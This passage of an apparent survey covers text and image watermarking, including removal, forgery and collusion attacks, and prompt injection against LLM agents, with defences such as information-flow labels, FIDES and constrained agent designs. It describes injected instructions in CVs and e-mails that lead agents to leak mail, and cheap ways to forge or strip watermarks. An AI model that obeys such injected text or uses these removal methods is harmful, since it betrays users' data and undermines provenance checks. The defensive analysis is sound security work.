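The rewrite in the example halved the surplus of green tokens from 30 to 15. When the watermark uses one preceding token to choose the green tokens, halving the surplus requires replacing about 29% of the text. SynthID-Text generally uses four preceding tokens, so replacing 13% is enough to halve its signal, and a thorough paraphrase changes much more than that.

A longer text can make up for the loss, but if the surplus per token is halved, the text must be four times as long to reach the same score. Delbianco and colleagues warn against counting only the surviving evidence, as if the detector could identify and ignore the spoiled tokens. In their simulation, this shortcut made a mark appear to tolerate nearly twice as much editing as it actually could.

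Text watermarks have recently become much more common. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that every Claude model released after August 2 would mark all its text with a method based on SynthID-Text, and that users could not turn this off. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) examines the argument that followed. Some users objected that the mark was useless because anyone could remove it, and others that nobody could escape it. Anthropic said the mark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite, which agrees with published tests of similar methods. More than 10,000 people bookmarked a removal tool within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

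For images, the counterpart of paraphrase is regeneration. The attacker adds noise to a marked picture and has an image generator clean it up, producing a picture of the same scene with new fine detail. As with StirMark, the attacker doesn't need to know how the mark works. NeurIPS hosted a removal contest in 2024 called Erasing the Invisible, and the winning team reported removing 95.7% of the marks with little loss of quality.

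### Forged marks

Zhao and colleagues point out that a watermark could help a company show whether its model produced a harmful text that people attribute to it. That works only if nobody else can add the mark.

Forgery was already a problem in the 1990s. PictureMarc, a marking program that came with Adobe Photoshop, gave each user a public ID and a two-digit password. In 1997 someone anonymously published a way to disable the password check. Petitcolas and colleagues note that an attacker could then impersonate any user, and with more effort could replace the ID in a picture that already had one. The attack exploited faults in the program rather than in the marking method.

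An attacker can learn part of a green-list watermark's secret by collecting a lot of the model's marked output and finding which words follow a given word more often than in ordinary writing. Those words are probably green, and a libellous text built from them will appear to come from the model. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could forge or remove the marks of several leading methods for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%.

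An undetectable watermark like the one Christ and colleagues proposed would prevent this, because it leaves no pattern that someone could count without the key. It would not prevent the simpler forgery of changing a name or inserting a "not" in a genuine marked text. If an attacker replaces three separate words in the 200-token example, about six tokens stop providing evidence of the mark, and the expected score falls only from 4.24 to about 4.1. The detector still correctly reports the company's mark, even though the attacker has reversed the text's meaning.

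A message authentication code would expose this forgery, but it would also reject every harmless edit. A watermark has to survive small edits to be useful, and the detector can't distinguish malicious ones from harmless ones.

### The argument of *Watermarks in the Sand*

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Hanlin Zhang and colleagues partly answered the question that Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn had left open. They assumed that an attacker has a marked text and two tools, one that makes small random changes to a text and one that judges whether the changed text is still as good. The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds, and repeats.

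If such changes can eventually lead from any good answer to any other, the attacker ends up with something close to a random choice among all the good answers, with no particular connection to the text the model wrote. A usable detector must rarely flag unmarked texts, so it will almost certainly not flag this one. The attacker needs to be able to recognise a good answer but not to write one.

The proof depends on both tools. It fails if nobody can judge quality reliably, or if the good answers form separate groups that small changes can't connect. Short factual answers may form such groups, although they also leave little room for a mark. Delbianco and colleagues stress that the result rules out a guarantee against every attacker with these tools, but doesn't make every watermark useless. Other researchers have proved that particular marks survive particular kinds of editing. The 1998 paper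 only asked the question, so Zhang and colleagues' proof is a new result, even though its conclusion would not have surprised StirMark's developers.

Vinu Sadasivan and colleagues found a different limit, which doesn't involve an attacker. Suppose a detector has to say which of two texts is more likely to be a machine's, when one comes from a machine and the other from a person. The chance that it ranks them correctly is at most

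*1/2 + D − D²/2*,

where *D* measures how different the two kinds of text are, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. If *D* is 0.1, the limit is 59.5%, not much better than tossing a coin. A watermark increases *D* for anyone who has the key, and rewriting reduces it again.

### Customers who compare copies

A fingerprint differs for each recipient, so recipients can look for it by comparing their copies. Suppose a studio makes two versions of every scene in a film, labelled 0 and 1, that look the same to a viewer, and sends each reviewer a different sequence. Ana's copy is 0011 and Ben's is 0101. They compare the files, see that scenes 2 and 3 differ, and can put either version of those scenes in the copy they leak. If they leak 0111, and that happens to be Carla's sequence, the studio will accuse her.

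Dan Boneh and James Shaw designed codes against this kind of collusion in the 1990s. They assumed that colluders can't alter a scene that is the same in all their copies, because the colluders can't tell that it contains a mark. Researchers call this the marking assumption.

Their basic code sorts the scenes into blocks. User 1 receives version 1 in every block. User 2 receives version 0 in block 1 and version 1 in all later blocks, user 3 receives version 0 in blocks 1 and 2 and version 1 after that, and so on. The studio keeps secret which scenes belong to which block. Only user 2 has different versions in blocks 1 and 2. Without her copy, the colluders can't tell the scenes in those two blocks apart, so they will use version 1 about equally often in both. If the leaked film uses version 1 far more often in block 2 than in block 1, user 2 must have helped.

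This code needs a great many scenes. Gábor Tardos later found a shorter one, in which the studio picks a secret probability for each scene and uses it to decide at random which version each user gets. To test a suspect, the studio goes through the leaked film. Suppose the version in a scene had probability *p*. In a common form of the test, the suspect's score rises by

*√((1 − p)/p)*

if the suspect's copy has the same version, and otherwise falls by

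*√(p/(1 − p))*.

If *p* is 0.1, a match adds 3 and a mismatch subtracts 1/3. An innocent user matches one time in ten, so the gains and losses cancel on average. Over *m* scenes, innocent users' scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation √*m*, much like the detection scores for unmarked images and text.

The colluders had to take every scene from one of their own copies, so their scores tend to rise. With *c* colluders and *m* scenes, each colluder's score grows roughly in proportion to *m/c*. For this to stand out from the random spread of √*m*, the number of scenes has to grow with *c*², and no code can fundamentally improve on that rate. Catching twice as many colluders therefore takes four times as many scenes.

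Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach openly borrowed these codes in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* to trace a text to a user even if several users had combined their outputs. Their method has two watermark keys for each position in the code, one for 0 and one for 1. When Ana asks for text, the program picks a random position for each block of the answer and marks the block with the key for her code's digit at that position. Giving every user a separate key would be simpler, but a detector would then have to try all the keys, and ChatGPT reportedly had more than 180 million monthly users at the time.

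Some positions may never come up. Covering all the positions in a 1,000-position code takes about 7,500 blocks on average, while covering 90% takes about 2,300. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach therefore used a later version of Tardos's code, by Boneh and two colleagues, that tolerates missing positions. To their surprise, accepting gaps made the method more efficient. The method still needs a lot of text, because each block must be long and unpredictable enough to hold a mark by itself, although a single block is enough to show that the model wrote something.

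Li and colleagues prove that such a gap exists even without collusion. When marks slightly favour some words, a detector can recognise model-written text of certain lengths with near certainty, but every method of identifying the user almost always fails.

Neural networks can leak too. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023), in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*, gave each customer a copy of a classifier trained to return particular labels for up to 1,000 trigger images. The owner plants these responses as backdoors, and Tardos's code determines which labels each customer's copy returns. If a leaked network appears online, the owner can query it with the trigger images and score each customer against the labels it returns.

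Colluding customers can merge their networks, which may break the marking assumption. Under that assumption, two reviewers can't produce a version of a scene that neither of them has. But a merged network may return a label that none of the originals gave. If it does, the old formulas for how guilty users score no longer apply. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González instead measured the scores in simulated collusions, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and could still identify customers who had taken part.

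### What the 2026 rules require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to mark generated content, took effect on 2 August 2026. Their marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing it is voluntary, but the Commission says companies that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them.

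Signatories normally have to use both digitally signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and texts of up to 200 tokens are exempt. This leaves plain text, which has the least room for a watermark, without a second mark as backup.

The drafters plainly knew about many of the old attacks. Signatories must test their marks against cropping, rotation, compression, and printing and scanning, the process StirMark imitated. They must also consider people who try to remove a mark or copy it onto other material. Most detectors must be free and public, which gives attackers an oracle, so the code encourages limits on how many queries a user can send. Companies may restrict text detectors to verified experts such as journalists and researchers until the technology improves.

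The code also requires less than the recording industry requested in 1997, since signatories don't have to promise that a mark is impossible to remove. They choose plausible attacks and measure how well their marks survive them, which is compatible with the impossibility results. However, the code lists paraphrasing and repeated translation among the ordinary changes that a mark should survive, which is harder to reconcile with published tests of text watermarks. That requirement is realistic for plain text only because it is qualified by the words "to the extent technically feasible".

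The 200-token rule has a similar problem. Texts just above the limit must carry a mark, but the simulation by Delbianco and colleagues suggests that ordinary editing can leave too little evidence for a firm conclusion in texts of about that length. They propose that detectors report "inconclusive" in such cases. They also warn that a missing mark doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. Anthropic acknowledges that a human text will carry a mark if Claude has edited it, so finding a mark doesn't prove that an AI wrote the text.

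The code sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies test their marks on internal ones, and involving outside experts is optional. Researchers who tested their own defences for image classifiers often chose attacks that were too weak, and companies could make the same mistake. The European Commission plans to review the code at least every two years.

Nemecek and colleagues could not test the marks in Claude or Gemini because no public detector gave them the access they needed, so they ran the published SynthID-Text code on two open models. The mark did not measurably change the quality of prose, and the detector did little better than chance on computer code. Anthropic says its mark doesn't identify users. The published method doesn't either, but a company could trace its customers by giving each one a different key, and no outside test would reveal this.

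## Separating instructions, data and permissions

In a prompt injection, an AI agent follows instructions in a stranger's text and uses its permissions for someone who lacks them, like the office print service with the salary file. Long before language models, security researchers had worked on keeping commands separate from content and on limiting the damage when a program confuses the two.

### Commands and content in one channel

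In the 1960s, American long-distance telephone exchanges signalled to each other with tones on the same line that carried the conversation. A 2,600-hertz tone meant a line was free. Callers who played that tone into the handset could take control of the line and make calls without paying. Telephone companies later moved the signals to a separate channel that callers couldn't reach, partly to prevent this fraud.

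The best-known case in software is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send requests to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever name a visitor types between the quotation marks in

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ' '`.

If a program inserts a visitor's name between single quotation marks in a database command, a visitor called O'Brien can break the command by accident. The apostrophe ends the quotation early, and the database tries to parse "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can do the same on purpose and write their own database commands after the apostrophe.

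A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately. The program first sends

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?`

and the database works out the structure of the command. The name arrives afterwards and fills the gap. By then the database has already settled which parts are commands, so it treats the name as a name whatever characters it contains. Nobody has to recognise a malicious name.

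*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* lists other faults of this kind and argues that structural remedies worked better than detecting attacks. Attackers used to write past the end of a program's data into the memory that controls it, until designers added length checks and made data areas non-executable. They also planted scripts in web pages, until programmers began encoding visitors' text so that browsers would display it instead of running it.

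### Why a language model is harder to fix

When the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022, he compared it to SQL injection. In December 2025 David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison could mislead developers into expecting a similar fix.

His example is a recruiter's system that asks a language model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV, and the model follows it. The attack resembles SQL injection, but a database has a parser that distinguishes commands from data. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data for a developer to enforce.

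Chat systems label each message as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. The software then joins the messages into a single string for the model to read. Developers can train the model to give some messages more weight, which makes attacks less likely to succeed, but adaptive attackers have still succeeded against models trained this way.

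David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. This is a judgement about current models, not a proof. A shop also never needs its database to treat a customer's name as a command, but people do ask agents to complete the tasks on a to-do list or follow the instructions in a file. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would therefore sometimes have to follow instructions in the data.

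He suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". He says developers should limit its actions with ordinary code and watch for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts. If the remaining risk is too high, they may have to avoid using a language model. He worries that the history of SQL injection will repeat itself. People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL, and became rare only after a decade of break-ins.

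### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The advice to limit what a program can do is much older. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight principles for designing secure systems. One was least privilege, which means giving every program and user only the privileges the job requires. Another was complete mediation, which means checking every access to every object.

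They also recommended fail-safe defaults, under which a program has no access until someone grants it. A mistake then tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a mistake in a system that allows access by default tends to let in an unauthorized user, and nobody may notice. Their principle of "psychological acceptability" requires protection to be easy enough that people routinely use it correctly.

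Least privilege alone doesn't help when a program needs privileges from two sources. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes such a case, which he calls a "nearly true story". About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, had given its compiler permission to write in the directory where the compiler was stored. The compiler kept statistics there about how people used the programming language. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

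According to Hardy, the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler then had some authority from the customer and some of its own, with no way to specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a command for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two kinds of authority. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

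Hardy's solution was capabilities. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. Under this system, the customer gives the compiler a ticket for the debugging file instead of a file name. A customer who has no ticket for the billing file cannot give the compiler one. The compiler has its own ticket for the statistics file and uses it only for statistics.

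The UT Austin lecture *The Confused Deputy* shows how to do this on a modern system. A launcher program with limited permissions opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. The clerk at the print service could likewise hand over an open document, but could not open the salary file.

Capabilities work for the compiler because a programmer can decide which permission each line of code uses. An agent with permission to read and send mail decides when to do each by predicting text, and a stranger's message may be part of its input. Giving the agent fewer permissions limits the damage such a message can do, but the agent can still misuse the ones it needs.

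Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different. They also related protection against confused deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted information can influence something people need to trust.

### Labels that follow information

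Ordinary permissions control who can open a file but not what happens to its contents afterwards. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) gives an example in which Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick opens it in a text editor that Harry wrote. The editor secretly copies the contents into a new file and gives Harry permission to read it.

Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data and restricting where labelled data may go. In the Bell-LaPadula model, developed in the 1970s, the labels are levels of secrecy. A program *s* may read a file *o* only if

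*λ(s) ≥ λ(o)*

and write to it only if

*λ(s) ≤ λ(o)*,

where *λ* is the level. Suppose Tom's file is secret and Harry is cleared only for unclassified material. When Dick runs the editor at the secret level, it can read the file, but it can write only to files that are secret or above, which Harry can't open.

Kenneth Biba reversed the rules to protect integrity, or how far people can trust the information. If *ω(s)* is a program's integrity level and *ω(o)* is a file's, the program may read the file only if *ω(s) ≤ ω(o)* and write to it only if *ω(s) ≥ ω(o)*. This keeps unreliable information out of reliable files. In a looser version, a program may read a less trustworthy file, but the program's level then drops to the file's level.

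David C quotes a similar rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The post doesn't mention Biba, but the rule is simple enough to think of without having read him.

Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gave the general theory. *A → B* means that information labelled *A* may flow into something labelled *B*, and *A ⊕ B* is the label for anything computed from both. If a program combines *a* and *b* and stores the result in *c*, the labels must satisfy

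*label(a) ⊕ label(b) → label(c)*.

Denning showed that under a few reasonable assumptions the labels form a lattice, so any two labels have a single least restrictive label that covers both, called their join. The join of "secret" and "unclassified" is "secret". A report that combines salary and medical records gets both labels. If every step in a program obeys the rule, so does the whole sequence.

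Denning also identified a leak that simple tracking misses. Consider the instruction

*if a = 0 then b := 0*,

and suppose that *b* starts at 1. If *b* is still 1 afterwards, an observer knows that *a* isn't 0, although the program never copied anything into *b*. Denning called this an implicit flow, in contrast to an explicit flow such as a direct copy.

### An e-mail summary with labels

Suppose Nadia asks an agent to summarise the latest e-mails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Omar. One e-mail is from her colleague Lena. Another is from a stranger, who sent it to both Nadia and Omar and included an instruction to send private mail to an outside address.

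Costa and colleagues' method labels each item by whether the agent can trust it and who may read it.

| Item | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Lena's e-mail | Trusted | Nadia, Omar, Lena |
| Stranger's e-mail | Untrusted | Nadia, Omar, the stranger |
| All three combined | Untrusted | Nadia, Omar |

If any part of a combination is untrusted, so is the whole. The permitted readers are the people who may read every part.

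Ordinary software applies two rules before each tool call. The integrity rule allows the agent to take a consequential action, such as sending a message, only if no untrusted information could have influenced that choice. The secrecy rule allows information to go only to people permitted to read it.

A basic agent puts both e-mails into its conversation, which then gets the label in the last row. If the model follows the stranger's instructions and tries to send private mail to the outside address, the integrity rule blocks the message. The secrecy rule blocks it too, because the address isn't among the permitted readers. The software doesn't have to recognise the stranger's text as an attack. But the integrity rule also stops the agent from sending Omar the summary, because the model chose that action after reading the same untrusted text.

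Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by hiding the untrusted text from the model that makes the decisions:

1. The agent fetches the e-mails. The software stores the stranger's under a variable name, such as `#mail_2`, and shows the model only the name.
2. The model asks a second language model, which has no tools, to summarise the e-mails. The software stores the answer as `#summary`, labelled untrusted and readable by Nadia and Omar.
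3. The model asks to send `#summary` to Omar.
4. The software finds that only trusted text influenced the choice of action and recipient, and that Omar may read the summary. It replaces the name with the text and sends the message.

Willison proposed using two models this way in 2023. FIDES adds the labels, and hides information only when showing it would make the conversation's label more restrictive. In the tests, it hid information based on trust but not secrecy, so it would still have shown the model Lena's e-mail.

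The stranger can still affect the summary, perhaps by making it empty or false. Requiring the message's text to be trusted as well would prevent this, but then the agent couldn't send any summary that drew on the stranger's e-mail.

The secrecy rule can also block legitimate work. If the stranger had written only to Nadia, Omar would not be a permitted reader of the summary. A designer could apply the integrity rule alone, assuming that Nadia meant to share whatever she told the agent to send.

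Some tasks require the agent to act on what a hidden message contains. For example, Nadia might ask it to add a meeting to her calendar if someone has requested one. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, and show the answer to the first model. That answer is too short to contain an instruction, but it can still be wrong, which would be serious if the question were whether a customer had approved a payment.

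### What FIDES achieved

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. When the agents used GPT-4o without the rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES, whose model could still choose to open hidden variables. With the rules in force, no attacks succeeded against either.

The zero depends partly on how Costa and colleagues counted. The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with the rules in force. The researchers inspected such cases by hand and excluded attacks that the software had blocked, messages that the rules allowed, and changes to text, such as a misleading summary, that neither altered the agent's actions nor leaked anything.

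Costa and colleagues also labelled a field, such as the body of an e-mail, as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but a real company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

The rules also stopped every attack on the basic agent, so hiding text mainly helps by letting the agent complete more tasks under those rules. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o without an attack. The averages weight the four settings equally.

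| Setting | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent under the same rules. Their averages show that this is a difference in percentage points. With o1, which reasons better, the advantage was 16%. FIDES did worse on travel tasks because the rules allowed most of the tools the basic agent needed, and GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of them.

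The FIDES paper calls the drop in completed tasks "modest". That word fits o1 without the rules, where FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic agent. It fits GPT-4o less well, since adding both FIDES and the rules cut completion from 84% to 50%. Many of the failures were intentional, though. Several banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the integrity rule forbids.

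All these tests used a single fixed attack, so they would be weak evidence for a defence that tries to recognise hostile text. This limitation matters less for FIDES because its rules compare labels, regardless of the attacker's wording. An attacker who knew the system would instead look for a wrong label, a harmful action that the rules allow, or an implicit flow.

FIDES doesn't prevent implicit flows, so someone who can see which tools the agent calls might learn something about the private data that led to those calls. Costa and colleagues chose not to block these flows because doing so would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. CaMeL, another system that tracks where data came from, also leaks information this way, and its designers demonstrated two examples.

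Costa and colleagues knowingly reused older security work in FIDES. They cite Denning's 1976 paper and later work on information flow in programming languages. Their diagram of combined labels, which runs from trusted and public to untrusted and secret, has the same structure as one in Sandhu's tutorial. They don't cite Biba, Hardy, or Saltzer and Schroeder, but by 2025 integrity levels and the confused deputy were common knowledge in security.

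### Agents with fixed limits

A developer can also protect an agent by designing it for a narrower job. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They describe six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

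| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it appears only in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model decides on its actions before it reads outside data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an e-mail |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Cause its own document to be misjudged |
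| Dual LLM | One model has tools but sees only variable names, and another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the text behind a name |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then processes the outside data | Change the data the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request once the model has turned it into something like a database query | Influence the query |

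Plan-then-execute is the closest to a parameterised query, because it fixes the structure before the untrusted data arrives. Context minimisation deals with a hostile user instead of a hostile document. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The chatbot turns the request into a search for current offers, and the software deletes the customer's words before the chatbot writes its reply.

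CaMeL is a code-then-execute system. According to *Adaptive Evaluation*, it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with no successful attacks of the kinds it was designed to stop, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. This drop of seven percentage points is smaller than the one FIDES had with GPT-4o, but the two tests used different models.

### Finer checks in 2026

Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* that checking whether an agent may use a tool is too coarse, since the parts of a single request may need different kinds of authority. Suppose an agent repairing a program reads a log of failed tests that an outsider could have influenced. The agent can reasonably take the name of the broken file from the log, but nothing in the log should cause the repair to be marked as approved or run twice. Santos-Grueiro calls this misuse of evidence "authority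 laundering".

Santos-Grueiro's system checks each field that affects the action, the exact effect of any code or command, and whether the action should happen at all. Trusted code can approve a value from an untrusted source for one particular use. For instance, it might confirm that a file name refers to something inside the project and let the agent use the name only to select the file to edit. Researchers in information-flow control call this kind of controlled exception "endorsement" when it accepts untrusted data, and "declassification" when it releases secret data. In 400 trials with coding agents, the system completed 231 tasks safely (58%), and Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorised action.

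Another approach is to work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. Progent, for example, uses a language model to write a list of permitted actions and ordinary code to enforce it. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in long conversations, described in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. When a conversation grows too long, the software uses a model to summarise the earlier part, and some popular coding agents then store the summary as if the user had written it. The summary may include material from outside documents, so a permission system that reads it can treat that material as the user's own words.

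Keeping the permissions from the first request would avoid this, but the agent then completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% when it got new permissions for each request. Fei and colleagues instead attach a message authentication code to each user message as it arrives. The agent can still read the summary, but the permission system accepts only the user's authenticated text and output from tools the developer has chosen to trust. No attack succeeded in 40 trials of this method.

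This is close to Hardy's problem, since text with two sources of authority was combined without marking which source applied to which part. Attaching a code to the text restores that distinction, much as separate tickets did for the compiler's files.

### The cost of labels and permissions

Someone has to decide how far to trust each source and what each tool may do. Costa and colleagues use an e-mail's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although other people may have received copies. *Adaptive Evaluation* warns that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. This is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

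Progent reduces the work by having a model write the rules. But when *Adaptive Evaluation* tested it with a small open model, the agent completed 27.1% of tasks under attack, down from 45.2% without Progent, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

When the rules block something the user wants, the software can ask for approval. Users who receive many such requests tend to approve them without reading them, and an attacker can try to make a harmful request look routine. Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement that protection be easy to use correctly applies to approval requests too.

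Label systems had similar problems in ordinary software. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder called systems that controlled information after its release "rare" and their mechanisms "incomplete". One early example, ADEPT, labelled each new file with the highest classification the program had encountered. Under such a rule labels can only rise, so a harmless note written after someone opens a secret file becomes secret too. Denning also found that a program cleared for top secret material could apparently copy it into an existing unclassified file.

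According to Sandhu, several products used labels by 1993, but mostly because of military demand. Armed forces had an advantage because they classified documents and cleared staff by law. Even so, each additional project doubled the number of possible labels. Four levels of secrecy and eight projects give 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 possible labels, and the military scheme that Sandhu describes used 21 of them. A design for commercial data processing used nine of its 192 possible labels and needed an exception to the secrecy rules for some system staff.

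Labels also could not stop every leak, even if a company used them throughout its software. A program with access to secrets can pass them to another program by varying its memory use in a pattern that the other program detects. Sandhu says that such covert channels could carry several million bits per second if nobody had tried to limit them, and that closing them could slow the whole system.

Writing on the blog Habitat Chronicles (2017), a supporter of capabilities blames resistance to them on "academic tribalism", engineers' wariness of new ideas and people's dislike of hearing that they are doing things wrong. This is one side's account. Hardy wrote that adding capabilities to an existing system sometimes combined the disadvantages of both approaches, and he wanted them to be the foundation of the whole system. That was a practical obstacle, because few companies would replace an operating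 system to get capabilities.

Agents make some of this easier. A developer can label the results of a few dozen tools instead of every variable in a large program, and the software can check each tool call as it happens. Tracking explicit flows this way had already proved practical on phones, where the TaintDroid system used it to follow private data.

Language models make labels less precise. In an ordinary program, an analyst can often show that a particular input had no effect on a particular output. Nobody can reliably do this for a language model, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything the model has read. One untrusted sentence is enough to make the whole answer untrusted, so FIDES has to keep that sentence out of the conversation.

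## How separate the research literatures are

A reference list records what one group of authors chose to cite. To find out whether a whole field has lost touch with its past, researchers collect thousands of these lists and measure how old the cited works are. The age of a citation is

*year of the citing paper − year of the cited work*,

so a 2024 paper that cites one work from 2020 and one from 2004 has an average citation age of 12 years.

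### The age of cited work

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. About 62% of the works these papers cited were from the previous five years, and about 17% were more than ten years old. The share of citations to work at least ten years old rose to about 30% by 2014, then fell to about 17.5% by 2021.

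Singh and colleagues define "citational amnesia" as the tendency not to cite enough relevant good work from the past. They admit that nobody can measure this directly, because an expert has to decide which old papers are good and relevant, and the age of the cited papers is only a rough substitute.

*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) compared the age of citations in 20 fields between 1980 and 2023, using samples from a database of about 240 million papers. NLP had the lowest average citation age, at 9.4 years, and machine learning averaged 9.6. Medicine and engineering fell between the two, so a low average isn't unique to AI. Mathematics averaged 11.5 years and history 14.9. The paper also reports declines from peak levels of 12.8% in NLP and 5.5% in machine learning, but it gives these figures both for citations to work more than ten years old and for average citation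 age, so it is unclear which measure they describe.

Funding may affect how much AI papers draw on older research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) studied about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and found that papers with company funding cited newer work than papers without funding.

### Forgetting or growth?

Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, doubt that researchers are forgetting much older work. They collected about 300,000 papers from a large preprint server and calculated the average citation age in each of 15 fields.

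| Field | 2013 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.61 | 7.24 |
| Language processing | 10.90 | 6.15 |
| Computer vision | 9.54 | 5.93 |
| Machine learning | 10.91 | 7.61 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.71 | 7.59 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 12.95 | 14.23 |

Nguyen and Eger think citation ages fell in AI because new knowledge arrives faster there and replaces the old. Simple arithmetic makes growth a plausible cause. The number of AI papers in their collection rose from about 3,000 in 2013 to 37,626 in 2022, or about 32% a year. Suppose a field's output always grows by a share *g* each year, and authors pick their references at random from everything published in earlier years. The average citation age is then

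*(1 + g)/g*.

If researchers cited earlier papers at random, the average cited paper would be 21 years old in a field growing 5% a year and about 4 years old in one growing 32%. Researchers don't choose at random, and AI hasn't always grown this fast, but growth alone could make citation ages fall a long way even if nobody forgot older work.

Wahle and colleagues reject this explanation. They adjust for growth by dividing the average citation age by the logarithm of the number of papers, and the adjusted figure for NLP still falls by 10.4%. But this adjustment lowers the figure whenever a field grows. If a field goes from 1,000 papers a year to 10,000 and its average citation age stays at ten years, the adjusted age falls by 25%. Wahle and colleagues also report only a weak link between growth and citation age in computer science over the whole period. But between 2010 and 2020 the correlation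 was −0.54, so citations tended to get younger as output grew, as Nguyen and Eger would expect.

Singh and colleagues' figures show that NLP papers had about 42% more references in 2021 than in 2014. If the share of old works fell from 30% to 17.5% over the same period, the number of old works in a typical paper fell by only about 17%. This suggests that the share fell mostly because authors added recent references, although they also cited somewhat fewer old works.

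In 2022, security papers and machine learning papers cited work of almost exactly the same average age. By this measure, security researchers don't draw on older work more than machine learning researchers do. But the average doesn't indicate which old works are missing. A paper on adversarial examples might cite plenty of old mathematics and nothing about spam filters.

Citation ages may soon be even harder to interpret. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) reports that language models tend to cite older work than human authors do, even when the comparison leaves out everything published since 2024. If authors let a model choose their references, a citation to an old work is no longer good evidence that anybody read it.

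### Maps of AI safety research

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map that groups scientific papers by how they cite one another. Their largest cluster on the reliability of AI systems had 4,406 papers, almost all on adversarial examples. A separate cluster of 967 papers mixed adversarial examples with data poisoning, backdoors and the use of AI in cybersecurity. Work on poisoning had thus partly separated from work on evasion, although security researchers had studied both in the 2000s.

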